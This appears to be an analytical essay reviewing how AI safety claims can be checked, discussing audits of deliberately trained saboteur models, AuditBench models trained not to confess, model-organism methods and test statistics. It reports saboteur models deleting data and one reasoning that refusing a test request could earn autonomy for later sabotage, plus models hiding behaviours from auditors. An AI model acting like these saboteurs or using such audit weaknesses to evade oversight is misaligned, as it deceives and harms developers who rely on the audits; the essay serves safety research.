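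Bowkis and colleagues doubt it. If developers train an agent to predict the results of honesty tests, it will learn about the tests, which may not measure honesty well. Splitting a hard question into easier ones helps people check each part, but existing methods can't combine the answers well when their errors are correlated. Carlsmith could reply that researchers can test this too, by scoring agents' forecasts of related events, and Bowkis and colleagues propose much the same experiment. The experiment would show whether agents can handle correlations in general, but not whether they have noticed the ones that matter in a particular assessment.

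An assessor could also be cautious and assume a high correlation. This avoids overconfidence, but at ρ = 0.5 even a thousand studies provide only about as much evidence as two independent ones, and the assessment might never show that the risk is low enough to release anything.

Chen and colleagues, who searched for ways to train out ten kinds of bad behaviour, offer another reply. They argue that their work avoids the danger because they judge fixes by an objective benchmark rather than by fallible human judgement. That is a good answer for the search itself, but people still have to choose the benchmark and decide what its results show about a model in use. The best fix for deception did far better on the benchmarks than in the later audit.

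A sceptic of Carlsmith's plan could add that it is hard to confirm that an AI critic has missed nothing, even though people can often confirm the flaws it points out. Researchers can plant mistakes and measure how often the critic misses them, but this only gives a miss rate for the kinds of mistake they thought to plant.

### Applying the checks to a safety claim

Each check used for scientific theories has a counterpart for safety claims, such as the claim that a certain model will not sabotage its developer's safety research. Some of these counterparts work better than others.

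In a transfer test, the model faces situations unlike those used to train and assess it. Chen and colleagues had a sensible rule for choosing such tests, which was to keep the mechanism of the bad behaviour the same and change the scenarios, subject or format. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for example, are different mechanisms, so a fix for one may not affect the other.

Testers cannot safely put a model in the situation that matters most, in which it could do real damage and get away with it. A simulation lacks that opportunity, and a scheming model would look for this difference. In an audit described below, a model that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company received an unauthorised request. It reasoned about whether the request was a test, wrote that refusing might earn it more autonomy for later sabotage, and then refused. Testers also often run evaluations with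 a fraction of the computing power that a model has in real use, according to FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*.

An audit of the research is the check least weakened when a safety conclusion can't be tested directly, because auditors can read a log of what people and agents did without anyone having to release the model. The log should show how often the developer retrained the model after a failed test. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) warns that repeated retraining can overfit to the tests and may even teach a model to hide its misbehaviour. The log should also show what each test covered. Three days after publishing its risk update, Anthropic revised it to clarify that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. Even a complete log can't show what would have happened in tests that nobody thought to run.

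The closest thing to a known-answer test is an audit of a model deliberately trained to have a flaw. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two versions without this training. An auditing agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A human auditor who did not know which models were the saboteurs read the agent's reports and some of the conversations, and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

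The agent's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged sabotage by the other two in its summaries of individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of summaries. Bowkis and colleagues worry that a combined assessment will count related evidence too many times. The agent's combined assessment instead left out decisive evidence, a simpler failure that a person could correct by reading the right conversations. The comparison was also unusually hard because the two harmless versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the released Sonnet 4.5.

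The audit caught all three saboteurs, which is encouraging, but three cases are too few to show that it would catch most saboteurs. These three also had no training in hiding what they did.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by training models not to confess. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An investigating agent could make ten guesses about each model's behaviour. With the best tool, at least one guess was right in 58% of runs. The same tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. Because success depended heavily on how the researchers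 planted the behaviour, these rates may not apply to flaws that arise in ordinary training.

Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published models that hide a decision rule, such as when to buy a car. These models had lost some of their ability to chat, and their reasoning no longer read like that of the original model. Planting the same rules by a gentler method repaired much of the damage. A common tool for reading internal activity got better at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. Tests on damaged models may therefore make that tool look worse than it is. Other ways of planting a flaw leave obvious traces in a model's internal activity, which would make such tools look better than they are.

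A developer could preregister a safety claim by recording, before training, which behaviours it expects and which results would stop the release. *Alignment Forecasting* describes a similar exercise, in which forecasters predict whether training on certain data will make a model misbehave. The researchers held back the five most capable models for the final test, to imitate forecasting a strong new model's behaviour from that of weaker ones. Leading language models were not good at forecasting by default, but a method that broke the forecast into parts did better than chance.

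Forecasts of a model's behaviour can help a developer choose safer training data. But researchers can check these forecasts only against misbehaviour that they can safely provoke and measure. They can't check a prediction that a model would behave well with real power until it has that power. Rare failures are hard to rule out even in harmless simulations. To show with 95% confidence that a model sabotages fewer than one task in a million, testers would need to run about three million tasks that resemble the real ones and find no sabotage.

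Attempts to refute a safety claim are better at showing danger than safety. One clear case of sabotage refutes the claim, but a failed search is evidence of safety only to the extent that the critics would have found sabotage if it were there. Ten critics who tend to make similar errors may be little better than two. Critics can also attack the safety assessment instead of the model. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team get an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. This would show which kinds of error survive review.

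An adversarial collaboration would be harder to arrange, because someone who thinks a model is safe and someone who thinks it is a skilful schemer both expect it to pass the behavioural tests. They would need evidence on which their predictions differ. They might look at the model's internal activity, or at weaker models trained in the same way, which should be worse at hiding a scheme if they have one.
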